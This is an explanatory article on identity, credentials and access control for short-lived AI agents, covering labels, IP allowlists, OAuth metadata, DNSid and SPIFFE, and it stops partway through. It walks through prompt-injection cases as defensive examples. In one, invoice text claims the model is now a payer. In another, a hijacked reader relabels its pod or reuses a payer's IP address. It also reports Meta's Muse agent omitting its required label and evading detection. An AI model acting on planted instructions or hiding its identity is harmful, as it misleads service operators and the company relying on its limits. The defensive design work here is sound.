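# Identity and tool permissions for short-lived AI agents

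## What a short-lived agent is, and what identity and permission mean for it

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output through tools until a task ends. A tool is any function, service or data source outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system. Some agents run for months, but many others are created for one small job. Software starts them by the dozen or the thousand, gives each a task and a few tools, and discards them minutes later. Whenever such an agent calls a tool, the tool's operator needs to know which program is calling, whose authority it uses, and whether to allow the request. Companies have had ways to establish this for employees and ordinary servers for decades, but those methods don't work very well for a program that runs for only two minutes.

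A company might use agents to process its suppliers' invoices. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the work among other agents that it starts, called sub-agents. The orchestrator may read all invoices and schedule payments up to €10,000. On each run, it starts 40 sub-agents from the same model, one per supplier, and each runs for two minutes. Thirty-eight may only read invoices, while the other two may also schedule payments up to €500. Each sub-agent is an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own task, context (the text that the model receives) and lifetime.

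### The agent loop

The cycle that makes a program an agent is short. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set it out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is work in progress, and its writers come from identity and security vendors, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. For one of the 38 reading sub-agents the cycle runs like this:

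1. The orchestrator starts the sub-agent and hands it a task in ordinary language: check this supplier's open invoices for duplicates.
2. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, sends the model that task together with descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model returns text. Part of it is a structured request that contains the name of a tool and the values to call it with, for instance a function for reading invoices and the supplier's number.
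4. The harness parses the request, attaches a credential and makes the network call to the invoice system.
5. The invoice system returns the invoices. The harness adds them to the model's context, and the cycle goes back to step 2.
6. Once the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or the harness reaches a limit on time or calls, the harness passes the result to the orchestrator and shuts the instance down.

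The model receives text and returns text. It does not connect to the invoice system, and nothing in the cycle requires it to receive a password or a key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a division in which "the model proposes" and the surrounding system checks who is calling, decides on the request and enforces the decision. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or to any credentials for its tools. Part of their reason is prompt injection, in which text planted in a document such as an invoice steers the model's output, since a model cannot disclose a key it has never received.

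The separation holds only if the builder maintains it. A sub-agent with a file-reading tool can pull a key from a configuration file into the model's context. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

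A builder has to attach a name and a permission to the running harness of one instance, because that is what the invoice system can check. "The agent's identity" can hardly mean the model's identity, since forty instances call the same model and the invoice system has no contact with it.

### Names, proofs and permissions

An identifier is a name for an agent, such as invoice-reader-17. It proves nothing by itself, because any program can send that string. A credential is data that lets an agent prove an identifier or a permission. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have a unique identifier and a credential that cryptographically ties the identifier to the agent using it.

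Authentication checks who is calling, such as whether the caller really is invoice-reader-17. Authorization decides whether to allow the request, such as whether invoice-reader-17 may schedule this payment. Either can fail while the other works. Even if the payment system is certain that the caller is invoice-reader-17, it should refuse the payment request, because that instance may only read. And if a thief presents a copied credential, the payment system may apply its rules correctly but to the wrong caller.

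The party whose authority a request uses is called the principal, and it can be a person, an organisation or a program. If a clerk in the accounts department starts the invoice run, the sub-agents act with part of her authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that the receiving service needs to know which program is calling, and also for which user, for which task and for how long.

Strong credentials usually rely on a key pair, which is two long numbers that a program generates together. The program keeps one, the private key, and never sends it to anyone. It can share the other, the public key, with anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. The program uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, a number that depends on the key and on every character of the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private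 key signed exactly this message. If someone changes €50 to €500 after the message is signed, the check fails.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, though. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given identifier until a given time. An issuer signs it, and the payment system already has that issuer's public key on file. To authenticate invoice-reader-17, the payment system checks the issuer's signature and then has the agent sign something new with the matching private key, which someone with only a copy of the certificate couldn't do.

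A token is data that a program attaches to its requests, mostly to show what it may do. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, so anyone who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. A key-bound token also requires proof of holding a particular private key, which the agent gives by adding a fresh signature each time it uses the token. A thief would therefore need the private key as well. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, proof of possession does not establish that the model picked the tool for an authorized purpose.

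### What a two-minute life changes

When a company enrols an employee, somebody opens an account by hand, a manager approves the access, and both last for years. If the invoice run takes place on 250 working days a year, the company starts 10,000 sub-agents in that time, too many for an administrator to approve individually. Software has to issue the credentials when each instance starts, which is why Kasselman and colleagues want the whole process to run without human help and to cope with high turnover.

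This creates a problem that Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, because an agent needs a credential to request its first credential. They propose that the first credential should only authenticate the running program, so that it doesn't become a master key. An issuer then grants authority for an action separately, after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

Identifiers outlive their agents. Payment records may contain the name invoice-reader-17 for years after the instance has gone. If a later run reuses the name for a different supplier, an auditor cannot tell the two instances apart, and any access rule for the first also applies to the second. Credentials can outlive their agents too, with worse results. A key valid for a year stays usable for more than 260,000 times as long as a two-minute agent needs it. NIST says more generally that short-lived agents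 are common, but that not everyone who runs them realises the agents' credentials and permissions must be equally short-lived.

The agent's short life partly helps here, because the company seldom has to revoke a credential that expires along with the agent. Kasselman and colleagues treat short expiry as an alternative to explicit revocation.

How much of an agent's identity should disappear with the instance is still an open question. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask industry whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be fixed or ephemeral, for instance tied to the task. Surapani and colleagues lean towards a stable identity record combined with brief, narrow authority, though they accept that other designs may suit other deployments.

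Permissions are harder still, because the 38 readers and the two payers run the same code on the same model. They differ only in the task the orchestrator gives them, and the orchestrator learns which suppliers need a payment only when it looks at the invoices. An administrator therefore cannot attach the right permissions to the program in advance. Security usually follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its work requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Kasselman and colleagues assume a planning step that turns the task into a list of required permissions, but their draft leaves that step out of scope. For now, whoever builds the system has to supply it.

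The invoice run is an easy case because its possible permissions are few and known beforehand, and only assigning them to instances has to be done at run time. A coding or research agent may need a tool that nobody listed in advance.

### What builders do without a scheme

Builders who skip all this still have to give the agent access to the invoice system, so they use whatever credential is at hand. Often it is an API key, a fixed string that a service issues for access to its programming interface (API) and accepts from anyone who sends it. It may instead be a service account, an account made for software, which several programs then share. The agent may also run on the clerk's laptop under her own login.

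Suppose the company gives the orchestrator and all 40 sub-agents the same API key. The key has to permit the orchestrator's work, so each of the 38 readers can now schedule a €10,000 payment. The payment system's log shows a single caller. If one sub-agent goes wrong, the company can block it at the payment system only by cancelling the key, which also blocks the other 40 agents. Using the clerk's login instead is no better, because the log then shows her reading the invoices of 40 suppliers at the same moment, and the agents can reach her mail and every other system her account opens.

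Fisher and Galluzzo count these habits among the old mistakes that agent builders are repeating, along with overly broad permissions and too much reliance on asking a human to approve each step. They object to shared credentials because nobody can later establish who did what. They write that static keys prove no identity, so any person or service that gets hold of one can call the API. They also say that API keys give broad, unscoped access, which is slightly overstated because many services let a customer restrict a key to certain functions. Restricting the key would not solve the problem in the invoice run, however, because a key shared by 41 agents must still provide the access that the most powerful one needs. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity".

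The NIST post draws on public comments and talks with industry, and contains no measurements. The available figures come from surveys, mostly by vendors. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 43% said that agents in their organisation used a shared or generic service account, and 31% said that agents operated under a human user's identity. But 52% reported an application or workload identity (a platform issues a workload identity automatically to a running program), and 36% reported a dedicated identity for the agent.

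These answers overlap, and respondents spoke for whole organisations, so the figures don't show what share of agents borrow an identity. They therefore don't support Baron's heading that most agents do. Baron also writes that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish between human and agent activity, but the fuller results show only that 68% could not do so "very clearly". The survey is more useful for understanding why organisations reuse identities. Asked how much work it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 43% of respondents gave a figure between one and ten days. That much work is reasonable for one agent design that will run thousands of times, but for a trial project it creates a strong temptation to reuse an existing account.

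A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, and Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn’t caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports the results. About a third of the companies gave every agent its own identity. At roughly 30%, agents used ordinary API credentials, so nothing distinguished them from other scripts. About four in ten had not worked out how identity and credentials should work for agents.

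Companies that design their APIs before the software around them are better organised on almost every count, yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies at the other end of the scale. This is probably because they also run many more agents, though the survey shows only a correlation. The exact percentages deserve some suspicion given who paid for these two surveys, but it seems safe to conclude that a large minority of organisations run agents on borrowed or shared credentials.

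The company's payment system can tell the 41 agents apart in three ways. Label-based identity uses a name, role or tag that somebody attaches to the agent, such as invoice-reader. Address-based identity uses the address where other programs reach the agent or where its request comes from, such as an IP address, a domain or a URL. Certificate-based identity uses a signed certificate or identity token that ties the agent's identifier to a key it holds.

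## Identifying agents by label

With label-based identity, a rule grants access to any agent that carries a given label. In the invoice run, the company could attach the role invoice-payer to two of the 40 sub-agents and set a rule that admits only this role and the orchestrator to the payment system. That takes a few lines of configuration and no cryptography. Whether it keeps the other 38 agents out depends on who can write the label and who checks it. Both differ a lot between an agent framework, a company's own servers and the open web.

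### Names in an agent framework

An agent framework is software that supplies a ready-made harness. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a sub-agent begins as a text file. The documentation from Anthropic requires only two fields in it, a name and a description of when to use the sub-agent. A third, optional field lists its tools, and the rest of the file is the prompt that tells the model what to do. A file for the invoice readers could look like this:

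```
---
name: invoice-reader
description: Checks one supplier's open invoices for duplicates
tools: mcp__invoices__read
---
Check this supplier's open invoices and report any duplicates.
```

Claude Code identifies a sub-agent only by the label in its file's name field, which anyone who can save a file in the right folder can write. The subfolder and the rest of the file don't affect its identity. An administrator can forbid a sub-agent with a rule that matches its name, but the rule won't match a copy of the file that uses a new name. A project file that uses the name Explore overrides Claude Code's built-in read-only sub-agent of that name, and the replacement doesn't have to be read-only. If two files in the same folder tree use the same name, Claude Code loads only one, depending on the order in which the file system returns them. If two files used the name invoice-reader and only one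 listed a payment tool, that order would determine whether the invoice readers had access to the tool.

Anthropic has added some protection based on who wrote the file. Definitions from an organisation's administrators take precedence over project and user files with the same name. Sub-agents from a plugin, an installable add-on, have the plugin's name and a colon before their own name. Claude Code skips project files whose names contain a colon, so a project file can't take a plugin agent's full name. Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code connects to tool servers defined in a project's sub-agent file only after the user has trusted the folder.

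These measures help against a file from a stranger's project, but probably less against the agent itself. In Anthropic's walkthrough, Claude writes the file, including the name and tool list, and Claude Code usually picks up edits within seconds. An agent allowed to write to that folder can therefore change what the next invoice-reader is allowed to do, unless another rule prevents it.

Permissions don't always apply only to the named agent either. When a background sub-agent needs approval for a tool call, Claude Code shows the user which sub-agent it is. But if the user approves the tool for the rest of the session, the approval covers every agent in the session that has the tool. A clerk who approved a payment tool for invoice-payer this way would not be asked again when another agent used it.

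A name inside a prompt is weaker still. Suppose the prompt tells a model it is invoice-reader and should follow the orchestrator's instructions. A supplier can put a line in an invoice that claims to come from the orchestrator and tells the model it is now invoice-payer. The model receives both the prompt and the invoice as text. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) states that an agent "does not reliably distinguish instructions from data". The paper proposes a design for running agents safely on Kubernetes and contains no measurements, but plenty of demonstrated attacks support this claim. The harness should therefore take the role from its own record of how it started the instance. The planted line may still make the model request a payment, but the harness will refuse the request.

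### Pod labels and network rules

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. It runs them in pods, each of which holds one or more programs that start and stop together. A pod can carry labels, which are pairs of a key and a value, such as role: invoice-payer. If the company gives each agent its own pod, it can protect the payment system with this rule:

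```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: who-may-reach-payments
  namespace: finance
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payment-system
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          role: invoice-payer
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          role: orchestrator
```

The upper half selects the pods to protect, and the lower half lists the labels of the pods that may connect to them. Both apply within one namespace, which is a named partition of the cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages). No other pod can connect unless a second rule allows it.

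Kubernetes leaves the enforcement to a networking add-on, and Cilium is a common one. As Cilium's documentation explains, the software gives each distinct set of security-relevant labels a number, and all pods with the same set share that number. In a sample listing from KodeKloud, a training site, one pod's set of five labels has the number 28075. With such a number, a payment request from one of the two payers goes like this:

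1. The orchestrator's harness asks the Kubernetes API server, through which every change to the cluster passes, to create a pod with the label role: invoice-payer.
2. The API server checks that the harness may create pods in this namespace, and stores the pod with its label.
3. The pod starts on some machine. Cilium on that machine gets the label from Kubernetes and finds the number for the pod's label set, say 28075.
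4. The sub-agent's harness opens a connection to the payment system.
5. Cilium on the payment system's machine works out the sender's number, either from the source address or from a field that the sending machine added. It has already translated the rule into a list of permitted numbers. Since 28075 is on the list, the connection goes through. A reader has a different number, so Cilium drops its packets.

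The harness gives the label to the control plane, the central services that record what should run in the cluster, and Cilium gets it from there. The agent never sends its role, so a pod label is far more reliable than a name in a prompt, although both are plain text that anyone can read.

Identifying agents by label also suits agents that come and go quickly. If the company runs 400 readers next month, nobody has to edit the rule or issue and renew 400 credentials, because each pod has its label from the moment the API server creates it. But until Cilium has the information to identify a new pod, it gives the pod the reserved number 5, which the rule above doesn't match. A two-minute agent's run could fail if its harness gives up after one refused connection, so the harness should retry.

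Cilium is designed to group pods, so using it to identify single agents works against the design. By default, it uses almost every label to determine a pod's identity number, so a label with a unique run number would give every sub-agent its own identity. Cilium's *Limiting Identity-Relevant Labels* advises operators of large clusters to avoid this, and mentions timestamps and hashes as labels to exclude. According to Cilium's *Security Identities*, there are also only 65,280 identities available within one cluster, because the numbers run from 1 to 65,535 and the first 255 are reserved. Forty sub-agents would use few of these, but a company that starts thousands every hour would have Cilium creating new identities all day.

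Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*. They write that an agent's identity is "not merely a label", and that each run of a short-lived agent needs a unique ID so that its actions can be traced to it, even if it lasts only seconds. The two designs serve different needs, because a network rule can keep out all 38 readers by matching their group, while an auditor has to know which instance acted. A builder can meet both needs by recording the unique ID somewhere that Cilium doesn't use to work out the number.

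Grouping agents by label fails when agents that need different access share a label. Claude Code's sub-agents work within a single session. If the company ran all 40 agents as sub-agents in one pod, they would share that pod's labels, and the network rule could only admit all of them or none.

The other danger is that an attacker can copy a label, because labels aren't secret. Anyone who may create pods in the finance namespace can create one with role: invoice-payer, and anyone who may edit pods can add the label to a running one. Suppose an attacker uses planted text to take over a reader whose pod holds a Kubernetes credential that allows editing pods. The attacker adds the label to the pod, Cilium assigns the pod a new number, and the pod can then reach the payment system.

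Podala Narasimha's design guards against this by trusting the control plane but not the agent process. Pods that don't need the Kubernetes API get no credential for it, and agents that do need it get read-only access by default. An additional check in the API server stops agents from changing deployments (templates from which Kubernetes creates pods) in their own namespace. The published version of this check covers deployments and one similar kind of object, but not pods. An agent with permission to edit pods could still relabel one, so a builder who copies the check should extend it to pods.

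### A name in a web request

A shop on the open web shares no control plane with its visitors. It does receive a user agent string, a line of text that a program sends with each web request to describe itself. The program's operator writes this line, and the shop cannot tell from the line alone whether it is true.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) rely on agents to label themselves, requiring each one to put "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string of every request. They also forbid agents to imitate human typing or get around tests meant to tell people from computers, and they let Amazon block any agent it chooses. The clause was still there in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*, an archived record of the terms.

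Two months later Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops and books appointments for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon started blocking the agent on 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine adds that Muse doesn't send the required text, and that Amazon had to recognise it by patterns in its traffic. Besides the missing label, Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replies that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads.

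Many websites use a file named robots.txt to list which pages each automated visitor may fetch, identifying visitors by their user agent names. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this did not help Amazon, because Muse gave no name to list. If Muse had sent "Agent/Muse", Amazon could have blocked it with a one-line rule, so an operator who expects to be unwelcome has a good reason to omit the label. Even an honest label would only have let Amazon accept or refuse every copy of Muse together, and Muse had passed ten million downloads by late November.

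Sending a false label is as easy as omitting one. The Infosecurity article compares the required text to stating one's name at an unmonitored door. Amazon's own shopping agent, AmazonBuyForMe, has the same weakness when it visits other companies' sites. *What is AmazonBuyForMe?*, from Known Agents, a service that tracks automated web visitors, notes that Amazon publishes no way to verify the agent, so finding its name in a server log "is only a clue". Amazon does publish the IP addresses used by another of its agents, Amzn-User, so a site can check whether a request with that name comes from one of them.

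Without a reliable label for agents, sites have to guess from behaviour, and they sometimes block agents they want. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Walmart's checks for human visitors unintentionally stopped Muse, even though Walmart is one of its retail partners. In Reuters' November shopping test, described in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Muse failed three times to buy a skincare set from Ulta, another partner. Ulta said that its automated protections had blocked some of the requests, which Meta disputed. Exempting every request that contains "Agent/Muse" wouldn't solve this, because any other program could send the same text to get past the checks.

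A self-declared label is a poor basis for granting access. It still helps sort cooperative visitors, and a site can complain of a breach of its terms when an operator omits the label. It is unsettled how well that complaint would hold up in court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 for allegedly concealing its shopping agents, and Engadget reports that an appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August 2026 without ending the dispute. Amazon was still blocking Muse at the end of November.

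### When a label is enough

A label is enough to grant access if a trusted harness or control plane writes it, the agent cannot change it, and the checker reads it from that trusted source. The text in a web request meets none of these conditions. A Claude Code agent name can meet them within its own session if no agent can write to the definitions folder, but the company's invoice and payment systems never receive that name.

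For the two payment agents, the company can meet the conditions with pod labels. The harness starts each payer in its own pod, with the label `role: invoice-payer` and no Kubernetes credential. It starts each reader the same way, but with a different label. If planted text then takes over a reader, the reader cannot relabel itself or connect to the payment system, whatever its model outputs.

An attacker would do better to target the orchestrator. Its harness writes the labels, but its model reads invoices written by outsiders and chooses which suppliers need a payment. If one of those invoices misleads the model, the harness may start a payer for the wrong supplier and give it a genuine label. The harness therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's output. It could, for example, start a payer only for a supplier whose invoice a person has approved in the accounts.

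The rule above cannot enforce the payment limits. Cilium admits or drops a connection regardless of the payment amount, and the rule admits both the payers and the orchestrator, so the payment system cannot determine from an admitted connection whether to apply the €500 or the €10,000 limit. The company could solve this with labels alone by running two entrances to the payment system, each with its own limit and network rule.

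Pod labels can't be used to tell which of the two payers scheduled a mistaken payment of €480, since both have the same label set and the same number. The labels also aren't visible outside the cluster, so if the payment system belongs to a bank, the bank can't see them.

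## Identifying agents by address

A bank outside the cluster can still see which address a request comes from. But "address" can mean several things, and each proves something different. An IP address, the number that networks use to deliver data to a machine, shows where a packet seems to come from. A domain name or URL shows who controls that name. A secret URL, or an address that a program computes from a key, shows that the program has the secret or key.

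### IP allowlists

An allowlist is a list of IP addresses from which a service accepts connections. The bank could list the company's public address, say 203.0.113.7, and drop connection attempts from anywhere else. An allowlist requires no new software on the agents and is harder to get past than a check on a user agent string. An attacker can put a false source address on a packet, but the bank sends its reply to that address, so the attacker normally can't complete a connection.

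An allowlist is much less useful for identifying which agent is connecting. A company's agents usually reach the internet through a gateway that replaces their internal addresses with one public address. The bank sees 203.0.113.7 whether the orchestrator, a payer or a reader connects, and perhaps also when the clerk opens the bank's website at her desk. A proxy, a server that forwards requests for other programs, hides the source in the same way. It can add the original address to each request as a line of text, but any program can write such a line, so the bank should rely on that line only if it comes from a trusted proxy.

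Inside the cluster, each pod has its own IP address, so a payment system there could list only the two payers' addresses. But all the programs in a pod share its address, and these addresses change regularly as pods are created and removed, as O'Reilly's *Kubernetes Networking Introduction* explains. ngrok, which sells software for controlling network access, warns that clusters also reuse address ranges, so a pod for payments and a pod for experiments can look identical at the network level.

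Suppose the harness adds each payer's address to the payment system's allowlist, and a cleanup job removes old entries every five minutes. Then this can happen:

| Time | Event | Who has 10.0.4.23 | On the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The harness starts a payer and lists its address | Payer | Yes |
| 9:02:00 | The payer finishes, and Kubernetes frees the address | Nobody | Yes |
| 9:02:20 | The harness starts a reader, and Kubernetes gives it the free address | Reader | Yes |
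| 9:03:10 | Text planted in an invoice takes over the reader, which connects to the payment system | Reader | Yes, so the firewall admits it |
| 9:04:20 | The reader finishes | Nobody | Yes |
| 9:05:00 | The cleanup job removes the entry | Nobody | No |

The reader has a payer's network access for as long as it runs. Unless the payment system also checks a credential, it will accept a payment request from the reader. The system's log will show only the address 10.0.4.23, which an auditor could easily trace to the wrong agent. A five-minute delay would hardly matter for an office computer that keeps its address for months, but it is longer than the combined running times of these two agents.

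The company can avoid this by having the harness remove the entry and close any open connections before Kubernetes frees the address. It could also keep each freed address out of use for longer than an entry can stay out of date.

Rules based on pod labels can have the same problem, because Cilium sometimes works out a sender's labels from its source address. *Could network cache-based identity be mistaken?* (Sun and Kohavi, 2022) describes how a new pod can get a dead pod's address while the network software still has the old identity cached. The post is better evidence that this fault is possible than that it is common today, because it is more than four years old and was written for Solo.io, whose products build on Istio, a partial competitor of Cilium.

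Broadcom's *Stale NodePortLocal DNAT rules cause external health check failures after Pod restart* documents a related bug in Antrea, another networking add-on. If someone quickly deleted a pod and created another with the same name, Antrea could treat both events as a single update and keep sending traffic to the old address. The reported harm was failed health checks and an outage, not unauthorised access, and newer versions fix the bug.

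IP rules work much better when the listed address belongs to something long-lived. *Network Policies*, in the official Kubernetes documentation, describes such rules for controlling traffic by IP address or port. The company could use them to let the readers connect only to the invoice system and the model's service. Then, if planted text takes over a reader, that reader can't send invoices directly to a stranger's server. The bank's allowlist is also useful as a second check. If a thief copies a bearer token from a log file and tries it from another network, the bank will refuse the connection.

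### A URL as the client's identifier

A service can recognise an agent's operator by a URL, which stays the same when pods and IP addresses change. This is now the preferred method for agents connecting to a service for the first time through OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues tokens that give a program limited access to a service. In OAuth, the program requesting access is called a "client", and every client needs an identifier.

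Developers used to register each client with each service by hand. That doesn't suit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, because MCP clients often connect to services they have no existing relationship with. MCP therefore relied on dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself and receive an identifier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this a critical security flaw because it creates a large number of anonymous clients. If every sub-agent in the invoice run registered itself, the bank would collect 10,000 client records a year. *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (WorkOS, 2026) points out that the registration standard doesn't require the bank to expire these records or clean them up.

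Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, deprecates this method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Here the client's identifier is a URL, and the authorization server reads the client's details there. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, set out the method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The company in the invoice example could publish this document:

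```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.example.com/invoice-run.json",
  "client_name": "Invoice run",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agents.example.com/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://agents.example.com/keys.json"
}
```

The last two fields mean that the client authenticates with a private key, and that the matching public key is at the given URL. The clerk then connects the invoice run to the bank as follows:

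1. The company's software sends the clerk's browser to the bank's authorization server. The request contains the document's URL as the client's identifier, and a redirect address where the software wants to receive the answer.
2. The clerk signs in at the bank.
3. The authorization server fetches the document. It must not follow a redirect to another URL, and Parecki and Smith recommend that it read no more than 5 kilobytes. It must also refuse URLs that lead to internal addresses, because a stranger could otherwise use them to make the server send requests inside the bank's own network.
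4. The server checks that the client_id in the document matches the URL character for character, and that the document lists the requested redirect address.
5. The bank shows the clerk the client's name and the host name agents.example.com, and she approves the access.
6. The server sends a code to the redirect address. The company's software exchanges it for an access token and signs this exchange with its private key.
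7. The software sends the token with each request to the bank's payment tool.

The signature in step 6 is optional. The example document from Model Context Protocol has no key, so any program could present the document's URL as its own identifier, and only the redirect check would connect the request to the real client. WorkOS argues that this check is enough to stop a phishing program, since the real client's document doesn't list the phisher's address. This is true if only the real client controls the listed addresses, but both WorkOS's example and MCP's list localhost, an address that means "this computer" on every computer. A malicious program on the clerk's laptop could wait for the code there and impersonate the real client.

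A key closes this gap only if the client can keep it secret, and an app that thousands of people download can't safely contain a shared private key. Parecki and Smith suggest that the developer keep the key on a server, which signs for an installed app after the app authenticates.

Even with a key, the bank learns only that the request comes from someone who controls the URL, not whether that party is honest. Parecki and Smith therefore suggest measures such as an extra warning for a client's first 100 users or for recently registered domains. They also warn that anyone who takes over an expired domain can assume the client's identity. The key doesn't prevent this, because the new owner can publish a different one at the same URL. The bank could revoke the client's tokens whenever the client's key changes, but honest clients also change their keys routinely.

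The URL normally identifies a product or its operator, so all 41 agents would share it. The company could publish a separate document for each sub-agent, which the draft permits. But an authorization server treats every new URL as an unrelated client, so the clerk might have to approve 40 new clients on every run. Parecki and Smith recommend a stable URL and say the method works less well for clients that can't keep one.

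A bank with a long-standing business customer probably doesn't need to accept unknown URLs, because it can register the company's URL in advance. Parecki and Smith expect many enterprises to do this. Builders should also check which version of the draft a service supports. MCP's July specification refers to version 00, but the draft's November version, 03, discourages a field that MCP's example document uses.

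### Agent cards and DNSid

Operators also publish addresses so that other agents can find their agents. In the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, the operator puts a file called an agent card at the path /.well-known/agent-card.json on its domain. The card lists the agent's capabilities, its skills and the addresses where it accepts requests. If a supplier published a card for its billing agent, the orchestrator could find where to send a question about a duplicate invoice without anyone configuring the address. The card's web address shows which domain published it, but the list of skills is the operator's claim. The company's readers don't need cards because no other organisation has to contact them.

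An agent card is of little help to an auditor who asks, months later, which company was responsible for an agent that has since gone. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, proposes a way to answer this with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, a domain-name company, which announced the proposal in June 2026. Each agent gets a domain name, and the responsible organisation publishes a short text record under it:

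```
_dnsid.invoice-run.example.com. 300 IN TXT (
  "v=DNSid1; gi=example.com;"
  "ek=https://example.com/dnsid/entity-keys.json;"
  "ku=https://invoice-run.example.com/dnsid/op-keys.json;"
  "lr=scitt:https://log.example.com/entries/3f9a;"
  "su=https://invoice-run.example.com/dnsid/status;"
  "sg=<signature>"
)
```

The field gi contains the responsible organisation's domain. The organisation's public key is at ek and the agent's own public key is at ku. The field lr points to a log entry, su points to a status page, and sg is the organisation's signature over the record. To verify a live agent, the bank would do the following:

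1. Look up the record and check its signature with the organisation's key.
2. Connect to the agent at its domain name over an encrypted connection, and check that the certificate there is valid for that name.
3. Read the log entry in which the organisation adopted the agent. Both the organisation and the agent must have signed it, so a company can't claim someone else's agent. The agent's present key must be the one in that entry or follow from it through logged key changes.
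4. Check on the status page that the agent is still active.

DNSid supplements a metadata document with a log whose entries nobody can change or delete. An auditor could therefore establish who was responsible for an agent and which key was valid on a given day, even if the domain has since changed hands. This would work well for the invoice run as a whole.

DNSid would work badly for individual sub-agents because it allows only one current key per agent name. Forty sub-agents with separate keys would need 40 names, each with its own signed record and log entry, on every run. DNS is also slow for an agent that lives two minutes. The record's time-to-live is 300 seconds, as in Ihsanullah's examples, so other servers can keep a copy for five minutes. If a server looks up a name before its record is published, it may also cache the "no such name" answer for a while.

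Ihsanullah writes that DNSid's governance and privacy properties are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain. Identity Digital has a commercial interest in this advice because it supports over 34 million domains and sells new ones (Identity Digital, 2026). A subdomain of a domain that the agent's operator already owns is also valid, and should be enough for an invoice run.

DNSid is still an individual's draft and not an IETF standard. It leaves the log's format to later documents, so two companies can't yet check each other's logs unless they privately agree on one. Even with a log, the bank might learn only a domain, and finding the person or company behind it can require legal process. If a platform runs agents for its users, DNSid identifies the platform, and the platform's own records have to show which user was involved.

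*DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) proposes a different use of DNS. The operator puts the agent's public key in the DNS record itself, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The bank can then authenticate each request, a step Ihsanullah leaves to other standards.

### Secret URLs and key-derived addresses

Some URLs grant access to anyone who has them, such as a file-sharing link that contains a long random string. The invoice system could create a separate URL of this kind for each reader, which returns only that reader's invoices and stops working after two minutes. This suits short-lived agents well because each instance gets narrow access without an account.

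A secret URL is a bearer token in the form of an address. People and programs handle addresses less carefully than passwords, so secret URLs end up in server logs, browser histories and error messages. The harness should keep them out of the model's context, like any other credential.

A program computes the address of its blockchain account from its own public key. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, the address is the last 20 bytes of a hash, a short number computed from the whole public key. An attacker who copies the address can't impersonate the program without the private key, so an address is a form of key-based identity.

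Every sub-agent could create such an address in a fraction of a second, without asking an issuer. If a sub-agent signed its payment requests, the bank could tell when two of them were signed with the same key. But an attacker can create addresses just as easily, and an address doesn't show that it belongs to the company or to a payer. To establish that, the bank needs a certificate from an issuer it trusts.

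## Identifying agents by certificate or signed token

An agent must get a certificate from an issuer before it can use one to prove its identity. An agent that started a second ago has no password or earlier certificate to show when it makes the request, and the issuer must decide without human help which identifier to give it.

SPIFFE is a widely used open standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. Under SPIFFE, a payer's identifier could look like this:

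```
spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-payer
```

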